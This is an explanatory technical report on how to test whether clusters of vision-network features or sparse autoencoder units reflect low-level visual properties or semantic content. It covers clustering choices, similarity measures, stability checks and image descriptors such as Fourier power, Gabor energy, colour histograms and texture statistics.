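# Testing whether clusters of neural network features reflect low-level visual or semantic structure

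## What is being clustered, and what could hold a cluster together

A vision network is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as a class label or how well the image matches a caption. In the process, it turns the image into long lists of numbers. To find out what the numbers stand for, researchers often start by grouping images that produce similar numbers, or parts of the network that behave alike. The groups tend to look meaningful, with one containing dogs, another beaches and another printed text. But beach photographs also share pale colours and horizontal bands, and the network may produce similar numbers for them because of those features, even if nothing in it represents beaches as such.

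Neuroscientists faced this ambiguity long before it arose for clusters in artificial networks. Recordings in 1972 found neurons in monkey cortex that seemed selective for object categories, but sceptics suspected that the cells were responding to simpler visual properties (Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2017, *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*). The paper gives the example of animals and tools, which differ in animacy but, depending on the pictures, may also differ in shape, colour and texture.

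### Units, activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a toy example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Here it outputs 0.67. Two other neurons in the same layer, with different weights, output 1.57 and 0. The list (0.67, 1.57, 0) is the layer's activation vector for that input. In real networks, these vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

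A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so each filter produces a map of responses rather than a single number. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about what to call a neuron in such a network. Some mean the filter, while others call the filter's output a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "unit" for one neuron or channel of a network, or one learned direction in its activations, whose response to an image is a number. Because the filters cover every part of the image, the network produces a separate activation vector for each patch. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches and also keeps a vector (a "token") for each. A mechanism called attention passes information between the tokens.

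Learned directions need more explanation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to get round this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, use, an activation vector x becomes a list f of non-negative numbers, and f then becomes a reconstruction x̂ of the original:

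f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is one direction, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction in x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the entries of f. The second term drives most entries to zero, so only a few directions describe any one patch.

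Each entry of f changes with the image, so it counts as a unit. Much of the literature calls these entries "features", but that word is more useful for the input property a unit responds to, such as stripes. The training objective does not refer to meaning. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the learned set as overcomplete, with more directions than the activation vector has entries, and notes that the usual training measures do not directly evaluate whether the directions correspond to meaningful concepts. In vision models, SAEs have found textures as well as object parts.

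### Clusters of images and clusters of units

Suppose a researcher records one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each image or patch and a column for each unit. The researcher can cluster this table in two ways, which answer different questions. Grouping similar rows gives image clusters, which are sets of images or patches whose activation vectors are close together. Grouping similar columns gives unit clusters, which are sets of units that respond alike across many images.

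*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) arranges the rows. It runs a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, takes the activation vector of one random patch from each, and lays the vectors out on a flat map with similar ones near each other. In the map for a middle layer, animal heads occupy one corner, with fur below them, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then the ground alone. In an earlier layer, patches with similar textures, such as fabrics, lie together, while later layers separate particular types of clothing. So what holds a cluster together can change from layer to layer within one network.

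Varma and colleagues study the columns. They trained SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and compared units from register tokens with units from outlier tokens. Register tokens are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Outlier tokens are the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest activation vectors, and they tend to sit in plain background regions. On a two-dimensional map of the SAE units, those from register tokens clustered by semantic category, while those from outlier tokens clustered around texture and background structure.

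An image patch has its own colour and content, but a unit can be described only through the images that drive it. Varma and colleagues took the nine patches with the strongest response for each unit and had a language model, Gemma 3, write a caption for them. The labels "semantic" and "texture" therefore describe captions of patches, not the units themselves. Which units cluster together also depends on the image collection. In a collection of safari photographs, a unit that responds to stripes and a unit that responds to zebras will rise and fall together, and a clustering method will join them. If enough striped shirts are added, the method will separate them, although the network has not changed. Image clusters depend on the collection too, since the atlas can only show activations that its million photographs produced, but a unit cluster is defined by correlation across a collection.

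A semantic description and a visual description can both be accurate for the same cluster. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 image patches, 100 show zebras. A cluster of 200 patches from this pool contains 90 zebra patches, 50 striped shirts, 40 road crossings and 20 window blinds. The semantic description is that zebras make up 45% of the cluster but 1% of the pool, and that the cluster contains 90% of all the zebra patches. The visual description is that every patch in the cluster has stripes, although 110 of the 200 are not of animals.

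### Low-level, shape and semantic properties

A low-level property is one that simple filters can compute from the pixels, such as colour, contrast, edge orientation, texture statistics or spatial frequency (how finely brightness varies, in cycles per image or per degree of view). In the constructed cluster, the regular alternation of light and dark is a low-level property. A shape property concerns contour or the arrangement of parts, such as roundness or the outline of a four-legged body. It is more complex than a low-level property but is not semantic, since a ball and a face can both be round. Semantic content is the kind of thing or scene an image shows, regardless of how it looks. A line drawing of a zebra and a close-up of a zebra's muzzle share semantic content but little else.

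The borders between these are a matter of convention. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) weighed the same three explanations for responses in monkey cortex. They state that low-level and high-level have no rigorous or agreed definition, and call their own categories operational, using the terms to refer to the complexity of the image processing behind each category. They classed aspect ratio (how elongated an object is) as low-level but granted that it could also be called a shape feature. Bracci and colleagues likewise treat category membership as abstract compared with colour, texture or even shape, and add that the distinction is not always clear-cut.

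Calling a cluster low-level can only mean that a particular set of descriptors, the numbers computed from the images to represent each property, accounts for it. Concluding that a cluster is semantic because the descriptors don't account for it is riskier. If they leave out a visual property such as curvature, whatever curvature explains will look like an effect of meaning.

### Why appearance and meaning go together

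The problem arises largely because kinds of thing have typical looks. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) measured these in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness*. They passed 50,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects, through a bank of 96 Gabor filters, each of which responds to light and dark bands of one orientation and one spatial frequency, and correlated the filter outputs with eight broad categories. Outdoor scenes correlated with horizontal orientations and high spatial frequencies. Buildings also correlated with horizontal orientations, but more strongly with vertical ones. Faces and other animate objects correlated with diagonal orientations and lower frequencies.

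A method that sorted photographs only by orientation and fineness of detail would thus separate faces from street scenes to some extent. A network that recognised faces perfectly would produce groups with similar orientation statistics, so the clusters would look much the same either way. Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues (2011), in *The “Parahippocampal Place Area” Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies*, point out that researchers who map category-specific brain areas sometimes overlook this overlap. They found that an area thought to encode places responds to edge information, and they present this as a replacement for the older account. The overlap alone does not justify this conclusion, since a region could respond to both edges and places, and could even use edge information to identify places.

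Clusters with the same category label can also have different visual causes. Efird and Zylberberg (2024), in *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain*, clustered models of people's brain responses to photographs and obtained two clusters of food images, one driven by colour and the other by shape. The label "food" describes both clusters accurately but doesn't explain what formed either of them. The activation atlas has a similar region, where round food and fruit are ordered mostly by colour, from lemons to oranges to figs.

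### The possible answers

The members of a cluster may share a low-level property, a shape property, semantic content or a mixture of these. A mixed cluster can have distinct parts, as the constructed cluster would if its 90 zebras formed a tight group inside a looser group of striped things. Alternatively, a single code can be both visual and semantic. Bracci and colleagues favour an account of this second kind for the human visual system, in which its regions code for object category, but in a format based at least partly on visual features.

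Something other than these three properties may also hold a cluster together, and position in the image is the most common candidate. Faces tend to sit near the centre of a photograph, and Henderson and colleagues found that the filter outputs carry more information about faces at the centre and more about indoor and outdoor scenes towards the periphery. Networks also introduce position effects. The atlas avoided patches at the image border because of artefacts there, and a sample that included them could produce a cluster of border patches.

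Finally, there may be no real cluster. On the atlas, sandy and rocky grounds blend gradually into beaches and then open water. A clustering method set to find twenty groups will cut such a gradient somewhere, and people will be able to give the resulting piece a plausible name.

Low-level and semantic explanations can be tested against each other only where they imply different results, and Bracci and colleagues argue that researchers should state each explanation precisely enough to make those differences clear. The table lists the expected results for a purely low-level cluster and a purely semantic one.

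| Procedure | If low-level properties hold the cluster together | If semantic content does |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Members have similar colour, contrast, orientation or texture; the kinds of thing may vary | Members show one kind of thing far more often than the pool does; the look may vary |
| Matched comparison | Different things with the same look fall in the cluster together | Different things with the same look separate, and one kind of thing stays together across looks |
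| Altered images | Members leave when the shared look goes, even if the thing remains recognisable | Members stay for as long as the network can still recognise the thing |
| Blind inspection | Raters fail to spot an intruder that has the same look | Raters spot an intruder that has the same look but is another kind of thing |

The first row is the weakest test, because both of its cells can be true of the same cluster, and in the constructed example they very nearly are. The informative patches there are striped things that are not zebras and the ten zebra patches that the cluster missed. The low-level explanation would gain support if those ten showed muzzles and hooves with no stripes in view, but would be harder to defend if they were as striped as the other zebra patches. A shape explanation needs its own rows, since it predicts that members will stay in the cluster when their colour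 or texture changes and leave when their contours are broken up.

### Sharing a property and being grouped by it

"This is a stripe cluster" may mean that all the members have stripes, which can be checked by measuring the images. It may also mean that the network groups the members because they have stripes, so that a patch without its stripes, but otherwise the same, would land elsewhere. This second claim is causal, and finding stripes in every member doesn't establish it. The 200 constructed patches might also all have high contrast, and the network might be grouping them by contrast instead.

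Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that the patch where a unit responds most strongly can be far from what causes the response. They studied SAE units in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One unit, which they labelled "Despair", responded most strongly at a patch of background floor. They traced the response to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the unit fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Attention had carried the information across the image. Anyone looking for a common property in the unit's top patches alone would have examined the floor and missed the pills and the face. Among the first 100 units they inspected by hand at each layer, such displaced responses were scarce before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22, so the risk of this mistake is greatest in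 the late layers, where people most expect to find meaning.

Intervening on the network is the obvious way to test what holds a cluster together, but the intervention has to target the right thing. Varma and colleagues switched off the five most active register-token units for each image, and the similarity between the network's altered and normal representations fell by 48.17%. Doing the same to outlier-token units reduced it by only 0.31%. But switching off the five least active register-token units reduced it by 47.05%, and they accept that the semantic identity of the units does not primarily determine the damage. The experiment shows that disrupting the registers harms the network, but it does not show why the units form the groups they do.

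*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a more specific manipulation, in which changing units that correspond to bird markings altered the species the model named, in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that later stages use those units. But editing activations only tests a unit's effect on the output. Testing the second claim, which concerns what in the image makes the unit respond, requires changing the image. Han and colleagues did this by starting from a blank image and adding back patches one at a time. The patches their tracing method had picked out recovered a unit's response more effectively than the patches where the response had been highest.

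## Forming the clusters so that the question can be answered

Altering an image can show what a cluster depends on only if the cluster has a fixed boundary, so that it is clear whether the altered image still falls inside. That boundary depends on the layer, whether each item is a whole image or a patch, the measure of similarity, the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. Each of these choices favors grouping by appearance or by meaning, so different settings could produce a cluster of striped things or a cluster of zebras from the same network and photographs.

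### Which layer

*DualToken* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clustered the same ImageNet validation photographs at two depths of SigLIP, a vision transformer that learns by matching images with captions. ImageNet has 1,000 object classes. Each layer of SigLIP produces 729 patch vectors per image, which the researchers averaged into one vector of 1,152 numbers. They then used k-means to group these vectors around 1,000 centres. At layer 6, one cluster contained window screens, monitor meshes and other grids, another contained scaly surfaces, and others contained images with the same dominant colour, such as red or blue. At layer 26, the clusters mostly followed what the photographs showed.

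The evidence for this is a set of example clusters, with no count of how many of the 1,000 fit the description. The set-up may also have sharpened the contrast between early and late layers. Averaging early patch vectors pools local filter responses over the whole image and discards their arrangement, which is roughly how texture statistics are computed. The number of centres also happens to match the number of ImageNet classes, so a late layer that separates the classes can give each its own cluster.

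SAE units show a similar trend. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six of the 24 layers of a CLIP model. Units in early layers responded to colours, simple textures and positions, those in middle layers to objects, and those in late layers to whole scenes. This evidence also consists of examples, and CLIP, like SigLIP, learns from captions. A network trained with a different aim may behave differently, so late layers can't be assumed to be semantic in every network. Song and colleagues trained a network of SigLIP's design only to reconstruct its input images, and when they connected it to a language model, the score on a visual question-answering test fell from 78.5 to 47.5. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained to reconstruct images grouped them by colour and texture.

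Depth within a single network doesn't show whether a feature is low-level or semantic either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 units on the tokens that DINOv2 outputs. It found units for objects and their parts, but also for object borders, lighting, motion blur, and the left, right and bottom of the picture. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found three groups of neurons that contributed to the class "bee" in a late layer of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. One group responded to bees, one to pink petals and one to green backgrounds. The last group could be responding to leaves or just to the color green, and its depth doesn't help to decide which.

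A layer's depth suggests what its clusters are likely to reflect, and comparing layers can add evidence. Suppose the constructed cluster of 200 striped patches stays together at layer 6, but at layer 26 the 90 zebra patches separate from the shirts, crossings and blinds. Something other than the presence of stripes must then distinguish the zebra patches at layer 26. The difference could be semantic, such as the presence of an animal, or visual, such as the outline of a leg or the way zebra stripes curve.

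### Whole images or patches

An average over patches favours whatever covers most of the picture. A zebra that fills 60 of SigLIP's 729 patches contributes about 8% of the average, and grass may contribute most of the rest, so the image could be placed in a grassland cluster. Many transformers also have a summary token for the whole image. Using it avoids this problem but tends to favour semantic content, because the token is often trained for recognition.

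Clustering single patches favours texture and object parts, because a patch may show only stripes. But in late layers, something elsewhere in the picture can cause a patch's response, as with the "Despair" unit and its spilled pills. Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" units, which respond across the background of a picture only if it also contains a certain object, such as a rabbit. When the researchers removed the object, the response vanished. A cluster of patches that excite such a unit would look like a collection of grass and carpet, so the full photograph should be stored with every patch.

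How patches are sampled also matters. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained its SAEs on ten positions from each image, sampling positions with large activation vectors more often. This saves computing time on near-empty backgrounds. But it also overrepresents strong edges and textures, so a clustering method will form more clusters from them.

### Similarity between images and between units

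For two activation vectors a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σₖ aₖbₖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here k indexes the units and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 but a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of 2.24. In early layers, vectors tend to get longer as contrast increases, so clustering on Euclidean distance can group high-contrast patches of every kind together. Cosine similarity removes much of this effect. Running both helps test whether patches are clustered because of their contrast.

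For two units u and v, the corresponding measure is the correlation of their response profiles over a set of images:

r(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Here uᵢ is the response of u to image i, and ū is its mean response. Unit clusters depend on the image collection, as the constructed pool of 10,000 patches shows. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for each of the 200 patches in the constructed cluster and 0 for the rest, and another outputs 1 for only the 100 zebra patches. Both output 1 for 90 patches, and their correlation is 0.63. If the researcher removes the 110 shirts, crossings and blinds from the pool, the correlation rises to 0.95.

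SAE units can also be clustered without using the images, by taking the cosine similarity between their learned directions. This can give quite different clusters from those based on which units fire together. Across 32,000 units, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between the similarity of two units' directions and how much the units fired together. They also found pairs with nearly opposite directions, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. Cosine similarity places the two units in each pair almost as far apart as possible, although they concern the same property. A researcher looking for an orientation cluster could therefore miss it unless they also search for strongly negative cosines.

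To compare neurons, Cao and colleagues cut photographs of one class into patches of several sizes and keep the 50 that excite each neuron most. They describe each patch by its average response in every channel of a layer, and cluster each neuron's 50 patches into what they call semantic groups. They then cluster these groups across neurons, and two neurons belong together if a group from one falls in the same cluster as a group from the other. This suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things, since a neuron can be grouped with some neurons for stripes and with others for snouts. However, the clustering uses only distances between activations and doesn't check for meaning, so a "semantic group" can consist of patches that are all green.

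### Similarity that ignores orientation

A unit for vertical stripes and a unit for horizontal stripes rarely fire together, and their directions may be far apart, yet for some purposes both are stripe units. In Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, the similarity measure allows for this. The work concerns mixed3b, the last of the early layers of InceptionV1, and proceeds in five steps:

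1. Turn each ImageNet photograph to 16 angles and mirror each result, which gives 32 versions including the original.
2. Choose ten points in the original, favouring those with large activations and staying inside a circle to avoid edge effects. Find the same points in the other versions.
3. For each point, join the 32 activation vectors end to end into one long vector of 32 blocks.
4. Train a variant of an SAE, the group crosscoder, that receives only the original's block and must predict all 32. Each unit's learned direction then has 32 blocks too.
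5. Compare every two units at all relative rotations and reflections, and keep the best match.

As a formula, the similarity between units i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

where dᵢ is the direction of unit i and g rearranges the blocks of dⱼ. For a rotation, g shifts the blocks round by some number of places. For a reflection, it swaps the rotated half with the mirrored half and reverses the order of rotation. With only four rotations, one number per block and no mirroring, a unit with direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a unit with direction (0, 0, 1, 0) have a plain cosine of 0. Shifting the second by two places makes them identical, so S is 1.

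Gorton displayed the result with UMAP, which reduces data to a few dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The units formed separate groups that largely matched families earlier researchers had proposed for this layer, including curves, lines and corners. One group ranged gradually from angular to curved shapes. A similar map for a standard SAE showed structure within families such as the curves, but the families were harder to tell apart.

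The maps are suggestive, but they don't establish that the families are separate clusters in the network. The comparison was by eye. UMAP preserves local neighbourhoods, so the width of a gap between two islands isn't reliable, and the method can split a continuous range into separate islands. The map of the standard SAE also used plain cosine similarity, so the clearer islands in the other map might come from the new training, the more forgiving similarity measure, or both. An appendix describes how to apply the same matching to ordinary SAE units, by recording their responses to all the transformed images, but gives no results. Even if the families are real, they group units by low-level and shape properties, so a clean island isn't evidence of semantic structure. The clusters also can't show whether units group by orientation, because the similarity measure ignores orientation by design.

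### Algorithm and number of clusters

K-means places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centre. It alternates between assigning vectors to centres and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. The method tends to form compact groups and will cut a long gradient into pieces. Graph methods, which link each image to its nearest neighbours, can follow a gradient and return it as one cluster. Neither behaviour is wrong, but k-means would split the activation atlas's gradient from sand through beach to open water into several "scene types", while a graph method would return one vague "horizontal bands" cluster.

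*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of method inside DeepCluster, a system that trains a network without labels. DeepCluster alternates between running k-means on the network's outputs and training the network to predict each image's cluster. When a graph method replaced k-means, almost a third of the clusters had fewer than 10 images and the largest had about 3,000, while k-means gave more even sizes. The resulting networks did about equally well on later tasks, so we can't use task performance to choose which set of clusters to interpret.

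The number of clusters can change the interpretation. In the constructed case, a small k might return the 200 patches as one cluster, which most people would call "stripes". With the same network and activations, a larger k might split them into zebras, shirts, crossings and blinds, all of which would look semantic. Caron and colleagues obtained their best results with 10,000 clusters, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the natural number of clusters need not equal the number of categories.

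The silhouette score is a common way to choose k, and Cao and colleagues use it for their patch groups. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the researcher picks the k with the highest average. Compact, well-separated clusters score highly whether they reflect low-level visual or semantic structure. It is safer to report results for several values of k and to state at which values the cluster in question appears, splits or merges.

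### Colour removal in DeepCluster

DeepCluster also shows how a decision made before clustering can rule out one answer, in this case that the clusters reflect colour. Before giving images to the network, Caron and colleagues removed colour by passing them through fixed Sobel filters, which respond to changes in brightness. They noted that unsupervised methods of the time often didn't work directly on colour. When they trained on raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour, which they considered of little use for recognising objects. With Sobel filtering, the first-layer filters acted as edge detectors.

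Their appendix compares results with and without the filtering that removes colour. A simple classifier that read the network's last convolutional layer reached 38.2% accuracy on ImageNet with the filtering and 30.6% without it. In the first layer, accuracy was lower with the filtering, at 13.4% compared with 18.0%. Removing colour helped the later layers carry information about object classes, but it did not remove the influence of appearance in general, since some filters in the last layer still responded to drawings, background blur or textures.

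Because this system's network never received any colour, the absence of colour clusters is not evidence that such networks are more sensitive to meaning than to colour. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by viewing a cluster's members as colour photographs, noticing that they are all green, and concluding that this is why they were grouped together.

### Assigning a new image to an existing cluster

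Tests that alter images need a rule for where the altered image belongs. With k-means, the researcher runs the new image through the network, takes the activation vector z from the same layer, and assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre μ:

c(z) = argminⱼ ‖z − μⱼ‖

Each new vector must go through the same processing as the original ones, with scaling factors from the original images. Caron and colleagues, for instance, reduced their vectors to 256 numbers, rescaled these to equal variance and set each vector's length to 1. Clustering again with the new images included would be a mistake, because the centres would move and an image could change cluster without any change in its own activations.

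The rule assigns every image to a cluster, even an image unlike anything in the original pool. It therefore helps to set a limit, such as the distance within which 95% of the original members lie, and to label anything beyond it "unassigned". It also helps to record the distance to the second-nearest centre. For example, if an altered zebra patch moves from 4.0 to 4.2 units from the stripe centre while the next centre stays 4.1 units away, the patch changes cluster but has hardly moved. Graph methods have no centres, so the researcher can use the mean of each cluster's members as a centre, or give the new image the most common cluster among its nearest neighbours.

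Each image can be scored by how strongly it excites a cluster of neurons. Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's response by its highest response in the image collection, then take the geometric mean over the cluster. For scaled responses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.19, while the ordinary average is 0.57. One neuron with a very weak response is enough to make the score low, so a high score means that the whole cluster responded.

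### Checks before interpretation

K-means starts from random positions and can end in different places, so the researcher should repeat it with many random seeds. The adjusted Rand index compares two of the resulting partitions by counting pairs of items:

ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

A is the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first partition, B the number in the second, S the number in both, and N the total number of pairs. AB/N is the value of S expected by chance. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose one run divides six patches into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then A = 6, B = 7, S = 4 and N = 15, and the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The two runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, which is much higher than the index because it includes chance agreement.

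A high index for the whole partition can hide one unstable cluster. To check a single cluster, the researcher can find its best match in each new run and divide the number of members the two clusters share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a new run splits the constructed cluster into its 90 zebras and the other 110 patches, the best match scores 110/200, or 0.55. This low score indicates instability, and the way the cluster split suggests what to test next. Clusters of SAE units also have to be checked across retrained SAEs, because clusters from a single ordinary SAE may be perfectly repeatable and still disappear when it is retrained. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs yield inconsistent units from one training run to the next, and they reduced this inconsistency by using a version that keeps each direction within the range of real activations.

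Repeating the analysis on other images requires the assignment rule. The researcher splits the photographs into two halves, keeping all patches from the same photograph together. They cluster each half separately, then assign the second half to the first half's centres. The adjusted Rand index between this assignment and the second half's own clusters measures how well the grouping carries over.

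Since k-means returns k clusters from any data, its results should also be compared with those from data that have no clusters. One way to make such data is to shuffle each unit's responses across images independently, which keeps each unit's range of values but removes the relations between units. If the real clusters have no better silhouette scores than the shuffled ones, there is little to interpret. Better scores are only weak evidence of distinct clusters, because a smooth gradient also passes this check. Fel and colleagues found that the pattern of joint firing among their units differed from both a random and a shuffled baseline, but they concluded that the units fire together without forming clear clusters.

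An untrained network is a more relevant comparison. Caron and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some photographs in a network with random weights. The matches for a sunset were quite good, which they attributed to its simple low-level structure. If the constructed cluster also appeared in an untrained network, it could be explained without any learning about zebras.

Near-duplicates can pass most of these checks. Frames from one burst of photographs, resized copies and overlapping patches share both their look and their content, so they form tight, stable clusters that cannot be used to tell which of the two matters. The researcher should remove them before clustering, using pixel comparisons and file records. The network's own activations are poorly suited to this, because a cut-off on them would also delete the closest members of genuine clusters. Keeping one patch per photograph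 removes the overlaps. If the 90 zebra patches in the constructed cluster came from a dozen photographs, they would amount to only about a dozen observations. Where near-duplicates have to stay in the pool, any later permutation test should move them together.

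## Measuring shared texture, edges, colour and spatial frequency

A cluster that passes these checks still needs a reproducible numerical description of what its members look like. Every descriptor used to produce these numbers ignores something, so the same cluster can seem uniform on one and varied on another. The researcher should compute all the descriptors on the image as the network received it, because most networks work on a shrunken copy of a photograph, and fine detail lost in the shrinking can't have influenced them.

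### Fourier power

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own orientation and spatial frequency. The power of a wave is the square of its strength. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, turn power into a descriptor by converting the image to greyscale, fading it out towards the borders so that they don't register as edges, and applying the transform. They drop the zero-frequency term, which holds only the average brightness, and divide the remaining frequencies into 12 bands, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The descriptor for band k is its share of the power:

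Eₖ = (sum of power in band k) / (sum of power in all bands)

The slope of the spectrum is a cruder summary. In most photographs, power falls steadily as frequency rises, so a plot of log power against log frequency is close to a straight line. If power falls by a factor of 100 while frequency rises tenfold, the slope is −2. Blurred or smooth images have steeper slopes than finely detailed ones. Regular stripes add a peak at one frequency, which is visible in the bands but has little effect on the slope.

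Neither version records orientation, since each band pools waves in all directions. Both also discard phase, the position of each wave relative to the others. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, scrambled the phases of synthetic textures to make noise images with the same power at every frequency. The second layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded more strongly to the textures than to the noise. Two groups of patches can therefore match in all 12 bands and still differ in ways that change an early layer's response. Okada and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*, add a second spectrum, which describes how the local energy of the image varies from place to place. When they preserved both spectra and randomised the phases, the result looked similar to the original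 texture.

### Oriented filters and local variance

To get the energy of a Gabor filter, the researcher applies two copies of it, offset by a quarter of a cycle, squares both outputs and adds them. The sum stays about the same whether a light or a dark band falls at the filter's centre. Averaging over the image gives an energy E(θ) for each orientation θ, and one number can then express how far the energy gathers in a single orientation:

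C = |Σ E(θ) e^{2iθ}| / Σ E(θ)

Doubling the angle treats 0° and 180° as the same orientation. Energies of 7, 1, 1 and 1 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give a concentration C of 0.6, and four equal energies give 0. In the constructed cluster of 200 striped patches, C averages 0.62 (SD 0.06), while the other 9,800 patches in the pool average 0.30 (SD 0.08). The gap of 0.32 is four times the SD of the patches outside the cluster.

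C does not depend on which orientation dominates, so vertical and horizontal stripes score alike. It also gives a score of 0 to a tartan with equal energy at 0° and 90°, even though a tartan has a clear pattern. Like any average over the whole image, C loses information about position. The GIST descriptor keeps some of it by recording the outputs of 32 filters in each of 16 regions, 512 numbers in all. This suits scenes, where the height of the horizon matters, but it also means that the descriptor changes when a striped shirt moves to the left of the frame.

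Local variance is a simpler measure. The researcher computes the variance of brightness within small windows, perhaps 8 by 8 pixels, and averages the results. The average separates gravel from clear sky but not from stripes or printed text. It is also sensitive to contrast, since doubling an image's contrast quadruples its variance.

### Colour histograms

A colour histogram divides the range of possible colours into bins and records the share of pixels in each. To compare two images, the researcher adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin, which gives 1 for identical histograms and 0 for images with no bin in common. If the bins are narrow, slightly warmer lighting can lower the score by moving most of an object's pixels into the next bin.

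Colour histograms ignore where colours appear in an image, so a shirt with red and white stripes matches a flag that is half red and half white. Colour still needs its own descriptor, because the frequency, Gabor and texture measures usually start by converting the image to greyscale. A researcher who used only those measures would miss the colour shared by a cluster of red things.

### Texture statistics

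Bark and gravel can have similar power at each frequency and orientation and still look different, because texture also depends on how the filter outputs relate to one another. Portilla and Simoncelli published the standard set of measurements for these relations in 2000. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity*, compute these measurements by filtering a greyscale image into maps for four orientations and four frequency bands. The simpler statistics are the means and variances of the pixels and of the filter maps. The rest are correlations between each map and shifted copies of itself, between maps for different orientations, and between maps for neighbouring frequencies. Comparing a map with shifted copies of itself detects repetition, because a map of regular stripes matches itself after a shift of one full cycle.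 Correlations between orientations help to detect junctions.

This version has 641 statistics, more than the number of patches in the constructed cluster. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* describes the same problem, with 740 parameters for 320 images, and reduces each group of statistics to a few principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* calls the choice of statistics somewhat ad hoc and cites evidence that they miss features tied to extended contours and boundaries. The statistics can still be computed for a picture of a single object, even if people wouldn't see it as a texture. *Textures vs Non-Textures* notes that people see gravel as a texture but not a single stone.

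Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-picked filters with the channels of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. For channels i and j in one layer, they compute

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k. The table of all these values is called a Gram matrix. Suppose one channel responds to vertical edges and another to red, each at two of four positions. If they respond at the same positions, with responses (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), G is 2. If they respond at different positions, it is 0. The Gram matrix thus records that edges and red coincide without recording where.

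Because these statistics come from a trained network, they can carry information about object class. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of the last pooling layer. It placed the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so this "texture" descriptor kept almost all of the network's information about object class. If the members of a cluster share late-layer Gram matrices, they may simply be the same kind of thing. This risk is small in the lowest layer, but that layer also captures little structure, since images synthesised to match it alone looked close to noise with the right spectrum. Classification accuracy rose gradually between these layers, so no single layer separates texture from meaning. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that human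 observers could also distinguish some object categories from images matched only in a network's summary statistics, and did best with broad categories, natural objects and colour.

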